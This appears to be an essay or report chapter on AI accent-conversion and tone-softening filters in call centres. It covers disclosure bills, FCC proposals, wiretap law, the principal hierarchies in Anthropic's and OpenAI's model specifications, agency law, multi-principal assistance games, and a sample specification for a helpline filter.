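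This would solve the problem critics of accent conversion complain about most. A worker could say "I'm in Manila" in a nearly American accent, and the customer would know where she was, but not that software was changing her voice.

A separate part of the bill would require a business that "uses artificial intelligence for customer service communication" to disclose that "a nonhuman, artificial intelligence or machine is being used for customer service". The business would also have to offer a transfer to a human operator in the United States.

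It isn't clear whether the bill's announcement requirement covers a human who speaks through a filter. The bill defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence real or virtual environments. An accent converter infers from the worker's speech what sounds to produce, and a business that runs one on service calls is using it for customer service communication. On this broad reading, the business has to make the announcement.

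The announcement suggests a narrower reading. Suppose a worker in Ohio has a strong Scottish accent and uses a filter. Her employer would have to tell the customer that a nonhuman is being used and offer him a human in the United States, even though he is already talking to one. If he accepted, the company could transfer him to a colleague using the same filter, because the bill doesn't entitle him to an unfiltered voice.

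The senators probably meant the narrower reading. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) summarises the bill's duty as applying when a consumer "is communicating with" AI. But the broad reading is closer to the words that trigger the duty, and it could also cover noise cancelling or a program that suggests replies to the worker. The bill requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, to write regulations within a year of enactment. These could settle the question, preferably with a different announcement for filters.

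Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It was still a proposal when the FCC described it in March 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. If it passes, companies would have a year before they had to disclose anything.

### The FCC and American Standard English

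On 26 March 2026 the FCC, which strictly limits how relay operators may alter conversations, voted to propose its own restrictions on foreign call centres. They would apply to telephone, cable and satellite television companies and their internet services, but not to banks or airlines. The companies covered would have to tell customers at the start of a call that someone outside the United States was handling it, and transfer them to an American call centre on request. The FCC also proposed to cap the share of calls that go abroad, and asked whether the limit should be 30%.

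Foreign call-centre staff would have to be proficient in written and spoken "American Standard English". The FCC describes this as the formal English of academia and business, and says the SAT, a college admissions exam, tests it. The SAT has no speaking section, so the example suggests the standard is about grammar and vocabulary. But the FCC also complains of "regional pronunciations", which suggests accents matter too.

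If the standard covers only words, an accent filter doesn't help a company comply. A worker who promises to "do the needful" is no more proficient if the filter makes her sound American. If the standard covers pronunciation, the filter might be a cheap way to meet it, or a way to cheat on the test. The FCC asks whether each worker should have to pass or whether a call centre's average score would be enough. It doesn't ask whether workers could take the test with a filter on, and it doesn't mention accent conversion in its discussion of proficiency. It says in a footnote that it isn't seeking comment on regulating AI specifically.

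An earlier FCC ruling might unintentionally cover accent conversion. In 2024 the agency decided that the legal restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI that resembles a human voice, and an accent converter produces such a voice. A company that called its customers with the filter on could, in theory, face the same consent rules as a robocaller. But a court would probably treat the two differently, because the restrictions are aimed at messages that play with no one there to talk to, and a worker using a filter can answer questions.

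### What companies and unions told the FCC

Industry groups also didn't mention accent conversion where they might have in their objections. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), which represent communications companies, argue that an English rule is unnecessary because many foreign call centres already set a standard and train workers in American culture. Some encourage staff to learn about American football teams, or hold office activities around March Madness, the college basketball tournament. Employers evidently tried to make workers seem less foreign before they had software to do it.

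The two groups oppose a compulsory location notice but suggest the FCC could encourage companies to be open about AI through a voluntary framework or a "safe harbor", which would protect companies that follow it. They don't say whether this would include telling customers about an accent filter.

The Communications Workers of America, a union, called the English rule a "xenophobic strawman", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). The union blamed poor service on working conditions instead, and cited a 2017 study of AT&T's foreign call centres in which workers in the Philippines earned between $1.60 and $2.05 an hour. If the union is right, an accent filter would not address the cause of poor service either.

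In Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*, Narayana, the chief executive of Sanas, criticised the FCC's vote. He argued that service doesn't improve just because the worker is in the United States, and that companies should concentrate on "removing the communication gaps that create confusion". He also warned that the extra cost would push companies towards automation, which Sanas now sells. In his published remarks, he doesn't say whether customers should know about the filter.

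Narayana is right that location is a poor measure of quality. EchoStar, an American telecoms company, told the FCC that its foreign call centres score about as well as its domestic ones. But the FCC had other reasons for its location notice, including letting customers decide whether to give a card number to someone abroad, and clearer speech doesn't address that concern.

Much of the opposition is about whether the FCC has the power to do any of this. In *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that no commenter seriously defended the FCC's legal authority, and that the rules would unconstitutionally restrict and compel speech. The FCC had itself asked about the constitutional question, and noted that it had required standard wording on phone bills before. A short factual notice seems easier to defend than a limit on where companies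 can hire.

The last round of comments was due on 29 June 2026. The FCC can now adopt, revise or abandon the proposal. Companies have no new duties under it unless the commissioners vote for final rules.

### "Without change in the form or content"

The US Communications Act defines telecommunications in a way that at first seems to exclude conversation filters. The term means sending the user's chosen information between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". S. 2495 uses almost the same words. A telephone company that altered a caller's accent would apparently be doing something other than telecommunications.

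The definition's implications depend on where the filter runs. If the software is on the worker's laptop, it converts her voice before the call enters the telephone network, and the carrier (the company that transmits the call) delivers exactly the sound it received. A call centre could also soften a customer's voice after the carrier had delivered it. In both cases, the listener hears altered speech, but the carrier did not alter it.

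The definition matters more if the carrier runs the filter in its own network, because then the information changes between sending and receiving. Even this wouldn't make the filter illegal, because the definition only sorts services into legal categories. Telecommunications services come with the traditional duties of a "common carrier", such as charging reasonable rates and not discriminating unreasonably between customers. Services that transform or process information generally count as "information services", which have fewer duties. A carrier that sold accent conversion as part of a call might therefore move that service into the less regulated category.

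It might also fail to, because not every technical change counts. Mobile networks compress a voice and rebuild it at the other end, and we still call the result a telephone call. A carrier could argue that accent conversion merely helps people understand each other, as a clearer line would. That argument is harder to accept for a filter that makes an angry man sound calm.

Moving to the information-service category could also change the regulator. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance argue that the FCC can't impose common-carrier duties on information services. They also cite a 2018 court decision that exempts common carriers from FTC regulation only for their common-carrier activities. The carrier's filter might then come under the FTC's ban on deceptive practices, which could help a misled customer more than the definition does.

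The definition doesn't create a loophole in S. 2495 either, because the bill covers "wire communication" as well as telecommunication, and the definition of that term doesn't require the content to stay the same. A company couldn't avoid telling customers where its workers are by arguing that it had altered their voices.

So this definition can't replace the rule on relay operators, because it describes a conduit without requiring anyone to act as one or to disclose when they stop.

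### When the vendor counts as an eavesdropper

California's wiretap law, written to stop people secretly listening to telephone calls, may give companies a stronger reason to disclose AI editing than any of the American proposals. Section 631 of the state's penal code prohibits outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without every participant's consent. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, so a call centre's liability can grow quickly.

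A company can't eavesdrop on its own calls under this section, because it is a party to them. It is harder to say whether its software vendor is a party too, and federal judges in California have given two answers. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court compared a vendor that recorded visits to a client's website to a tape recorder in the client's hands. The vendor hadn't used the data for itself, so the court treated it as part of the client. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge treated a vendor as an outsider if it was capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it never did.

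The second answer is worse for AI vendors, because they could use recordings that pass through their servers to train their models. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers sued over Google software that transcribed and analysed their calls to companies including Verizon. Google argued that it was only providing a tool. The judge adopted the capability test and let the case continue. Later that year, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, another judge allowed a claim by a woman who had ordered a pizza by phone from an AI system. She alleged that the vendor used customers' calls to improve its own products. Both early rulings decided only that the claims could proceed, not whether anyone had broken the law.

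None of these cases involved a filter, but we can apply their reasoning to one. If a program like Sanas's runs on the worker's laptop and sends no sound or data back to the vendor, it is hard to see how the vendor could be listening. With a cloud service like Tomato.ai's, a court would ask what the vendor could do with the worker's speech, which may include the customer's details. A tone filter that processed the customer's own voice in the cloud would carry more legal risk.

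A vendor might also argue that its filter doesn't learn the "contents" of a call, because it processes sounds and never produces a transcript. That argument could work for a filter that only lowers the volume, but it is less certain for one that uses the surrounding speech to determine whether the worker said "vest" or "west".

The simplest protection is consent, which companies usually get with a message at the start of the call. To reduce its risk under the wiretap law, a company would want to say that a vendor may listen to or process the conversation. It wouldn't need to say that the vendor changes anybody's voice, because the law covers who hears the call, not whether they hear it accurately. A customer could agree to the processing and still think the worker was hearing him as he really sounded.

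### Should notice be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring notice is that people can't make allowances for a change they don't know about. It is strongest for a caller whose own voice the software softens, because he doesn't hear the result. It is somewhat weaker for a customer listening to a worker whose accent has been converted, because he hears the result and may understand more of what the worker says. But even he might ask the worker to repeat an important number if he knew that software had rebuilt the worker's speech.

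Fraud is a less convincing reason to require notices. The FCC warns that some scammers learned their trade in legitimate foreign call centres, and cites an FBI report that Americans lost at least $1.3 billion to call-centre fraud in 2023. An accent filter could help a scammer pass for a bank employee in Ohio, but a scammer won't obey a rule about notices. If every honest company announced its filter, customers might start to trust any voice that came without an announcement. Hanging up and ringing the bank on its published number protects people better than knowing which accents are real.

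Companies object that notices waste time. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, argues in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a letter to the FCC, that a location notice adds friction at the start of a call, when first impressions matter. It also expects needless transfers, which may make customers wait again and repeat their problem. The group cites a 2012 study which found that outsourcing hardly affected satisfaction once companies answered quickly and solved the problem. These are decent arguments against a right to transfer, but weak ones against a one-sentence notice about a filter, which takes about five seconds and requires no transfer. A customer can also be satisfied with a call and still think he should have been told.

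The worker has a better objection, because an announcement that software is changing her accent tells the customer, before she has said a word, that her employer considers the accent a problem. It also invites the prejudice that the filter might have shielded her from. If the customer can demand an American instead, she could lose her job. According to the FCC, the average customer service worker earns $5,115 a year in the Philippines and $46,372 in the United States, so companies send work to Manila largely because it is cheaper. If many customers asked for transfers, her job would depend on whether the saving still outweighed the trouble.

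A vaguer notice, like the one about "voice clarity" that Telus promised, would embarrass the worker less but tell the customer less. Combining the accent notice with a location notice, as lawmakers may be tempted to do, would be the worst arrangement for the worker. An accent notice could tell customers that software has adjusted her voice without saying which country she is speaking from.

Notices also lose their effect when people hear them constantly. Under the broad reading of S. 2495, a company might have to announce the use of AI on every call where software removes air conditioner noise. Customers would soon ignore the announcement, as most of them presumably ignore the message that their call may be recorded. If the rule covered only changes in accent, emotion or wording, customers would hear fewer notices and have more reason to listen to them.

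The wording can also affect how customers see the worker. Hohenstein and colleagues found that people thought worse of partners they suspected of using AI, and a customer who hears that a "nonhuman" is being used may well suspect that the worker is a chatbot. It would be more accurate to say, "You're speaking to a person, and software is adjusting how she sounds." That might still put some customers off, but secrecy also causes suspicion once it becomes public, as Telus found.

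A voluntary scheme would avoid some of these problems, and companies with nothing to hide might join. But employers gain most from saying nothing when customers wrongly believe the worker is nearby, so the scheme would be least likely to reach the customers who most need a notice.

The worker's objection doesn't apply when the software changes the customer's voice, because telling him that he will sound calmer to her reveals nothing about her accent or country. Some callers might respond with crueller words, which matters to employers who have a duty to protect their staff, as they now do in Japan. But a company that can warn a caller about his language can also tell him that the worker won't hear him shout, and ask him what is wrong.

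## Writing down what an AI owes to two parties

A notice that a filter is running doesn't settle whose side the filter should take when the caller and the worker want different things. AI developers have addressed a similar question in published rules about whom their models should obey and how the models should treat everyone else. These rules are for language models, so they could apply directly to software that translates speech or rewrites chats. The people who build and install accent converters can also follow written rules, though the converters themselves can't.

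### Anthropic's example of a translator

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a constitution in January 2026 describing how Claude should behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products with Claude) and users (the people who talk to Claude through those products). Claude should generally treat an operator's instructions like those of a fairly trusted manager, and follow reasonable ones even when the operator gives no reason.

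Other people in a conversation are non-principals. In Anthropic's example, someone who uses Claude as a translator is a principal, and the person they're talking to isn't. Claude should still care about the other person's wellbeing. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

This fits the tenant with the translating earbuds quite well, since her software owed the landlord accuracy but not a good rent.

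Anthropic also wants Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, whether or not they are a principal. This standard applies to sincere assertions, meaning Claude's own claims that something is true. When Claude rewords an angry customer's chat message, it arguably asserts nothing, because the message is the customer's. But the worker who reads it will believe the customer wrote those words.

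The constitution is less clear about a filter that an employer installs. The employer is the operator, but the caller could be a user or a non-principal. If he is a user, he has some protections that the employer can't remove. For example, Claude shouldn't manipulate him against his interests, and should direct him to emergency services if a life is at risk. If he is a non-principal, he gets honesty and consideration, which are harder to enforce. The translation example doesn't settle this, because one of the people in it asked for the translation, while on a filtered service call perhaps neither person asked for the filter.

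### Whose instructions count for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. The highest are OpenAI's fixed rules, followed by rules that only OpenAI can adjust, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context by itself can override. A developer is whoever builds an application on the model, which for a filter would usually be the vendor. Material that the model only processes, such as quoted text or a recording, has no authority by default.

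The caller's standing therefore depends on how an engineer connected the software. If his chat messages reach the model as a user's messages, he can give it instructions, although the developer's instructions outrank his. If they reach the model as quoted text to edit, the model treats "please stop changing my words" as another sentence to reword. It may not be able to correct this, because it can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its output relates to what that person sees.

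The model should consider third parties' likely goals when an instruction is unclear, and should prefer actions that disrupt non-users as little as possible. By default, it shouldn't mislead third parties, even by withholding something that would materially change their understanding, but a developer or user can override this with an explicit instruction. An employer who wanted to soften messages secretly could have the developer write, "Make angry messages sound calm, and don't mention it." OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, which it enforces separately.

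OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants people to state such changes explicitly because an explicit instruction keeps a departure from the usual standard of truthfulness "transparent and legible". That works when the person giving the instruction is also the person reading the result. In a call centre, the developer and perhaps the employer can see the instruction, but the caller can't.

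OpenAI's rule on transforming text is more useful for translation. The model should change only what it was asked to change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for small additions to code that contains a bug. The model makes the additions and leaves the bug alone. If a person had asked for the same thing in a chat, the model would also mention the bug. A translator that followed this rule would keep the landlord's "if" and any rudeness. But the rule wouldn't protect the caller from softening, because the developer asked for it.

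Two other rules would affect filters in ways OpenAI may not have had in mind. A model that speaks may use only a preset voice selected by the user or developer, and developers can't remove this restriction. Read literally, it would stop an OpenAI model from converting a worker's accent while keeping her own voice, or from imitating the speaker's voice when translating.

Under the other rule, the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm when it identifies a dangerous situation. Suppose the woman whose father needs oxygen had typed her complaint, and a filter built on an OpenAI model had read that the spare cylinder would run out tonight. The filter ought to do something, but in OpenAI's examples the model warns the user it is talking to, and a filter that can only reword messages has no obvious way to warn anyone. It should at least leave her message as she wrote it.

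OpenAI gives developers broad freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors. That is a reasonable argument for an app that people choose, but the daughter chose an oxygen machine supplier, probably without knowing that it used a filter, and she can't switch suppliers tonight.

OpenAI has updated the *Model Spec* twice since that version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and mention no change to the treatment of third parties.

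Anthropic is stricter about deceiving outsiders, and OpenAI is more precise about which instructions take priority. Both assume that somebody is entitled to give the model its job, and neither addresses whether an employer should use a model to filter other people's conversations.

### Serving the person who runs the filter

One answer is that a filter should serve whoever runs it. This is hard to dispute when the user has installed it for their own conversations. The tenant brought her earbuds to help her rent a flat, and it would be absurd for the filter to give the landlord's wishes the same weight as hers.

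There is also a good argument for this answer when the filter belongs to a company. If one party gives the instructions, everyone knows whom to blame for bad ones. A filter that weighed everyone's interests itself would be less predictable, and its vendor would in effect be deciding how strangers should talk to each other. OpenAI similarly defends its ranking by arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, it would have to adjudicate morality on a very broad scale.

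The daughter's call is the hardest case for this view. Her supplier runs the filter and wants calm staff and short calls. The filter can serve those aims perfectly while making her father's emergency sound like a routine repair. The supplier may not benefit either, since it surely doesn't want a customer to die. But it chose the settings months earlier, with ordinary calls in mind, and nobody at the company is reconsidering them during her call.

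Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed a better version of this answer in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They worried about assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which appear to act for the user but may subtly benefit the company that made them. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make them transparent, and put the user's interests first. They suggest treating loyalty as a design goal alongside values such as fairness and privacy, supported by market pressure, regulation or both.

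For tone softening, the most natural user is the worker, since she listens to the result. A loyal filter would then put her relief ahead of her employer's call times. It would also tell her if the software reported to her manager how often she used it. This is better than serving the employer, but it does nothing for the caller, who isn't the user.

### Serving the person whose voice it changes

A filter could instead serve the speaker. People hold speakers responsible for how they sound, so it seems fair to let speakers decide. Hancock and colleagues' definition of AI-mediated communication fits this approach, since it describes software acting "on behalf of a communicator". So does the American rule that leaves a relay caller in control of the call. A worker could have her accent converted if she wanted, or refuse if she regarded it as part of her heritage.

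But the man who screams about a refund he has already received is a speaker too. He wants the worker to hear all his anger. A filter loyal to him would leave it in, and might even make him sound more frightening if he asked. A fraudster who wants to sound like a bank employee in Ohio is also a speaker with a preference about his voice.

So the speaker's wishes can't decide every case. They are a better reason to let the speaker veto changes than to let the speaker demand any change at all. We rarely think people have a duty to sound different for our convenience, but we do think they have a duty not to deceive or terrorise us. Even a veto is hard to defend in the case of the man with the refund, because it would let an abusive caller switch off the worker's protection.

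### What it takes to serve both

The third answer is that a filter should serve both people jointly. That requirement is easy to meet in a clinic, where *In the Middle, Not on Top* proposes using an open mediator.

Agency law has long dealt with people who serve two principals, such as an estate agent who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under it, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must deal fairly and in good faith with each. The agent must tell each principal that they also act for the other, and disclose any other facts that they should know would reasonably affect that principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows those facts or doesn't want to. The principals can then consent to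 an arrangement that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty.

The law doesn't treat software as an agent, so these duties don't bind a filter, but they are still a useful standard for the people who deploy one. A company that claimed its filter served both sides would have to tell the caller that the software was changing his voice and was also working for the worker or the company, and then get his consent. This is more demanding than any of the notices in the last section, which could leave a caller thinking the software was there only to help him.

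Consent on a service call is weaker than it looks. Unlike an estate agent's client, who can find another agent, a caller who needs his internet fixed can't easily reach the company another way, so he will agree to almost anything in the recorded message. The worker may also agree because her manager expects it. Consent from both would mean more if each could refuse the editing and still go ahead with the call.

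Joint service is hardest when the two parties' interests really conflict, and informed consent doesn't remove the conflict. An estate agent who represents both sides and knows that the seller would accept $20,000 less can't use that for the buyer without betraying the seller. California forbids such a dual agent to tell the buyer without the seller's express permission. The buyer's own agent then knows what the buyer most wants to know but can't tell him. A filter would have the same problem if it detected that a caller was about to accept a smaller refund and also advised the worker. The safest solution is a filter that doesn't collect such information.

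Florida goes further and bans dual agency in house sales. A broker there can work with both sides as a "transaction broker", who owes them honesty, fair dealing and skill but not undivided loyalty. These limited duties may be a more realistic model for filters than full loyalty to two people.

### Serving neither

The last answer is that a filter should serve nobody and only relay what people say, as strict believers in the conduit view want interpreters to do. This answer is the easiest to check, because we can compare what went in with what came out without working out anybody's interests. It also gives the vendor no excuse for quietly favouring the client who pays.

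This rule suits translation fairly well, but taken strictly, it forbids all tone softening and accent conversion, even when both people want them. A worker who has listened to screaming for six hours couldn't use a filter in the seventh, even if the caller would gladly accept a softer voice on the line. Even a translator can't be a perfect conduit, because it has to choose how polite the speaker should sound in the new language, whether or not it takes sides.

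It seems best to choose the principal by who needs the change, and then to limit what the filter may do to the other person. For tone softening, the principal should be the worker, because protecting her is the only good reason to soften a caller's voice without his asking. The caller is then a non-principal, and the people running the filter owe him notice and a fair chance to convey how serious his problem is. The employer pays for the filter, but paying to protect a worker doesn't entitle it to have customers' speech edited for its own purposes.

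### Assistance games with several people

Suppose we wanted a filter to serve several people at once, and to learn what they wanted instead of following fixed settings. Researchers have studied a simplified version of this problem, called an assistance game. A robot acts for a person but doesn't know at first what that person values, so it has to learn by watching what they do. The two share a goal, so the person has every reason to teach the robot honestly.

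*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people with different values. Each person first demonstrates what they like by acting for themselves. The robot then works out everybody's values and combines them into one objective. It might maximise the total score (the utilitarian criterion) or the score of whoever does worst (the egalitarian criterion).

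People now have a reason to mislead the robot. Each person's result has two parts:

result = α × value of their own demonstration + (1 − α) × value to them of what the robot does next

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on the demonstration. If α is large, a person who pretends to want something else loses a lot, because they have to live with what they chose while demonstrating. If α is close to 0, the person loses almost nothing by pretending and may change what the robot does for a long time afterwards.

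A dial that sets the strength of a tone filter shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 10, the caller wants it at 4, the worker wants it at 8, and the software averages their requests. If both are honest, the Dial is set to 6. But if the caller asks for 0, the average falls to 4, the setting he wanted. The worker can respond by asking for 10, which raises it to 5. The software then has two extreme requests from people whose preferences are fairly moderate.

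Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulated five-by-six grid, where a robot watched two people and inferred a single set of values from both. The squares had three features, which one person valued at 0.9, 1 and 0. That person did best by behaving honestly when the other cared only about the first feature, but when the other cared only about the third, the researchers' program found a misleading route that served that person better. They tested only these two pairings, but the result makes sense, since you gain more from exaggerating when the other person wants something you don't.

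### Why voting theory makes this hard

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this trouble affects almost every way of making a collective decision. If people can have any preferences at all and the procedure involves no chance, someone can sometimes gain by voting strategically, unless the procedure has at most two possible outcomes or makes one person a dictator. Fickinger and colleagues showed that the same holds for their robot when α is small enough. Gibbard later showed that the problem extends to procedures that use chance.

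For a filter with three or more settings, this means no formula can always combine the wishes of a caller and a worker and also guarantee that each does best by being honest. The company could avoid this problem by offering only "on" and "off", or by letting one person decide. Many real products do both, and this simple approach may be more reasonable than it looks.

The theorem assumes that preferences can take any form, so its conclusion can be avoided when they are more limited. On a single dial, people usually have one favourite setting and like others less the further away they are. The software could then use the lower of the two requests. If the caller's favourite is 4 and the worker's is 8, it would choose 4. The worker can't raise it by asking for 10, and the caller already has what he wants, so neither gains by lying. But the rule can still be unfair to the worker, because it lets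 either person, including the man screaming about his refund, turn the filter down to nothing.

Fickinger and colleagues tried another remedy, making dishonesty leave people worse off. In one version, people take turns controlling the robot, and then the robot acts once, choosing the option that the largest number of people like best. Let C be the most that anyone's favourite option could be worth to them, and ε the smallest gap in worth between anyone's favourite and their next choice. Honesty is everybody's best strategy if each person has more than 2C/ε turns. If C is 1 and ε is 0.1, that means more than 20 turns. With fewer turns, someone might accept a few bad results to mislead the robot.

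A call centre would have trouble meeting that condition. A worker could easily show a filter her preferences twenty times in a morning, while a caller may ring once a year. A system that learned from what people did would learn a great deal about the worker and almost nothing about the caller, even if both were completely honest.

A robot that serves one person can choose that person's favourite option once it has seen it. When a robot serves several people, Fickinger and colleagues proved that learning only their favourites can lead it to keep making the wrong choice, with losses that grow for as long as it runs. For example, the caller may prefer no filter and the worker strong softening, while a milder filter with a notice would suit both nearly as well. Software that asked each person only for a first choice would never discover this. The researchers also designed a method in which the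 robot refuses to carry out a choice that the same person has made before, which encourages people to reveal a full ranking. This method limits how bad the outcome can be but doesn't guarantee the best one.

A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), described a "collegial" way to learn people's preferences, in which people first do some useful work for themselves and the robot then maximises their total welfare. This gets around Gibbard's theorem without making one person a dictator or limiting the choice to two outcomes, because the work has real consequences for the people who do it. The nearest equivalent for the oxygen supplier might be to offer anyone who claims an emergency a visit tonight, whenever an engineer is free. The daughter would accept at once, but somebody who only wanted to jump the queue might turn down a visit in the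 middle of the night.

### What newer experiments add

Experiments with language models have since tested some of these choices on people. Huq and colleagues' political chats come closest to directly comparing an assistant that serves one person with one that considers several. The groups mixed more when they used the second kind, but that doesn't show that each user would have wanted it.

An assistance game would not have predicted that the juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment would feel less safe when an AI passed on their objections. The robot in the game optimizes only for outcomes, but the juniors also cared about who seemed to be speaking. A filter that tries to satisfy both people may be easier to pressure than the one-sided agents in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, because it has no clear reason to refuse either person.

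### Three options and three rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rule for combining people's interests. A company is considering a tone filter for its helpline. It can leave calls alone, soften angry voices secretly, or soften them openly and show the worker an indicator when the caller is angry. Scores from 0 to 10 describe how well each party does on average.

| Option | Caller | Worker | Company | Total | Lowest score |
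|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Covert softening | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Disclosed softening with an anger indicator | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

Covert softening gives the worker the most relief and the company the shortest calls, but some callers fail to get across how urgent their problem is. With the notice and the indicator, callers do as well as they would without a filter, but calls take longer, and the worker gets less relief because she still knows that someone is furious with her.

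If the company picks the highest total, it chooses covert softening, with 18 points. If it picks the option that is best for whoever does worst, it chooses disclosed softening, where the lowest score is 5. A third rule is that nobody may do worse than with no filter. This rules out covert softening, because the caller's score falls from 6 to 3. It allows the other two options, and disclosed softening is better because the worker and the company gain and the caller loses nothing.

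A majority vote would also choose covert softening, because the worker and the company both like it best.

### What the rules assume

Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same to everybody. When softening goes from disclosed to covert, the caller loses 3 points, the worker gains 2 and the company gains 3, so the total rises by 2. If the caller's points counted double, his loss would be 6 and the total would fall by 1. Disclosed softening has the higher total once his points count for more than about 1.67 times the others'. Nobody has a unit for comparing a missed emergency with an afternoon of shouting, so a company that reports a total has made a moral judgement in choosing its scales.

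We also have to decide whose gains and losses to count. Without the company, the totals are 8 for no filter, 10 for covert softening and 11 for disclosed softening, so covert softening wins only because of the company's gain. A company's profits matter to people, including workers who need their jobs. But it is odd to let the gain of the company that installed the filter outweigh the interests of the person whose voice it changes.

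The rule that favours the worst-off requires us to compare how well off people are, even though it doesn't require equal units. Someone might object that a caller with a score of 3 is better off than a worker with a score of 3, because his bad call ends in ten minutes and hers go on all day. If we add 3 to each of the caller's scores to reflect this, the lowest score under covert softening becomes 6, the lowest under disclosed softening stays at 5, and the rule now favours covert softening. Covert softening also still has the highest total, because every option gains the same 3 points.

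The rule that nobody may do worse avoids both comparisons. To apply it, we only need to know whether each party is better or worse off than they would have been without the filter, so we could measure the caller's outcome in minutes and the worker's in sick days.

However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the company installed covert softening last year and now treats that as the baseline. Switching to disclosed softening would take the worker from 7 to 5 and the company from 8 to 5, so the rule would forbid it. The rule would then protect the arrangement of whoever acted first and quietly. That is a good reason to measure gains and losses against the unfiltered conversation, whatever the company does now.

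Even "without a filter" is ambiguous, and a company can make almost any filter look generous by comparing it with doing nothing to protect the worker. The worker's score of 2 applies only if her employer would otherwise leave her to put up with the shouting. Japanese employers now have to take measures against customer harassment, so the fair comparison there might be with a worker who can warn a caller, end the call and take a break. If that gave her a 6, disclosed softening at 5 would leave her worse off, and the company should give her those options instead.

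The rule is also rather strict. It would rule out disclosed softening if the notice annoyed callers enough to lower their score from 6 to 5.9, however much the worker gained. Few people would insist on that. A more sensible version would allow small losses, such as a few seconds spent listening to a notice, and forbid serious ones, such as a missed emergency. Deciding which losses are serious requires a little of the comparison between people that the rule was supposed to avoid.

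An average score of 6 for callers can hide a disaster for one of them, so the scores would have to come from careful testing, with rare calls scored separately.

### A specification for one filter

OpenAI suggests writing down in advance what an AI may do on someone's behalf, including which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. A company could do the same for a filter. The specification below is for a tone filter on the helpline of a firm that supplies home medical equipment. In it, the worker is the principal and the caller is a non-principal.

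| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The filter reduces the strain of listening to shouting. The company may not use it to shorten calls. |
| Permitted edits | It may lower sudden loudness and take the harsh edge off a caller's voice, up to a fixed limit. |
| Forbidden edits | It may not change words, pauses, crying or the speed of speech, replace the caller's voice, or make him sound pleased. It may not alter the worker's voice. |
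| Notice to the caller | A message before the call tells him that the worker may hear his voice softened, that this is to protect staff, and that he should mention anything urgent. |
| Notice to the worker | Her screen shows how much the filter is changing the voice and how often this customer has called about the same problem. |
| Control | The filter starts each call switched off. The worker can turn it on after 30 seconds, turn it off at any time, and replay the last 10 seconds unaltered. Managers see only how much the whole team uses it. |
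| Records | If the company records a call, it keeps the original sound, and notes when the filter was on. |
| Conflicts | Safety comes first, then the caller's chance to explain his problem, then the worker's comfort. The company's call times don't count. |

The rule on conflicts needs some detail to be useful. If the customer's record lists equipment that someone needs to stay alive, the filter stays off until the worker has confirmed that nobody is in danger. The rule relies on the company's records because software that analyzes only tone can't reliably distinguish fear from anger. If the caller asks the worker to hear his unaltered voice, she turns the filter off, unless she has already warned him about abuse. If the software can't process a sound reliably, it lets the original through.

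The worker would then hear the daughter's call unedited. Her father's record lists an oxygen machine, so the filter would stay off, and the screen would show that this is her third call. The worker would ask whether he has enough oxygen and learn about the spare cylinder.

The man with the refund gets 30 seconds to explain himself at full volume. The worker confirms that he has his money, turns on the filter and warns him about his language. He demands that she turn it off, and she can refuse because she has warned him. If he carries on, she ends the call, since a stronger filter would only help her endure something she shouldn't have to. If he tells her that he knows where her office is, she can replay the sentence in his real voice before she decides whether to report it.

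A worker might fairly complain that, on a day with forty angry callers, those 30 seconds add up to twenty minutes of unfiltered shouting, which covert softening would have spared her. The company could find out why so many customers are angry, shorten the wait for those whose records show no essential equipment, or give her extra breaks.

The rule about essential equipment will sometimes fail too, because a record may be out of date or the daughter may ring from a number the company doesn't recognise. The worker should therefore ask every caller whether anyone is in danger before she turns on the filter. The question takes about five seconds, and a caller can answer it without shouting.

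## Testing whether a filter serves both people

A specification can limit how a filter changes a caller's voice, but the medical equipment supplier would still have to check how the filter affects real calls. Workers might miss emergencies, or go home as exhausted as before. Call centres already track many measures, but most of these can improve while either the caller or the worker is worse off.

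### Scores that improve while somebody loses

Vendors of accent conversion rely heavily on handling time and satisfaction scores. Handling time falls when a worker solves a problem quickly, but also when she books a Thursday repair for someone whose oxygen runs out tonight. Satisfaction scores often come from people who answer a survey right after the call, before they know whether the promised engineer will turn up.

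Engineers prefer word error rate, which looks more objective:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

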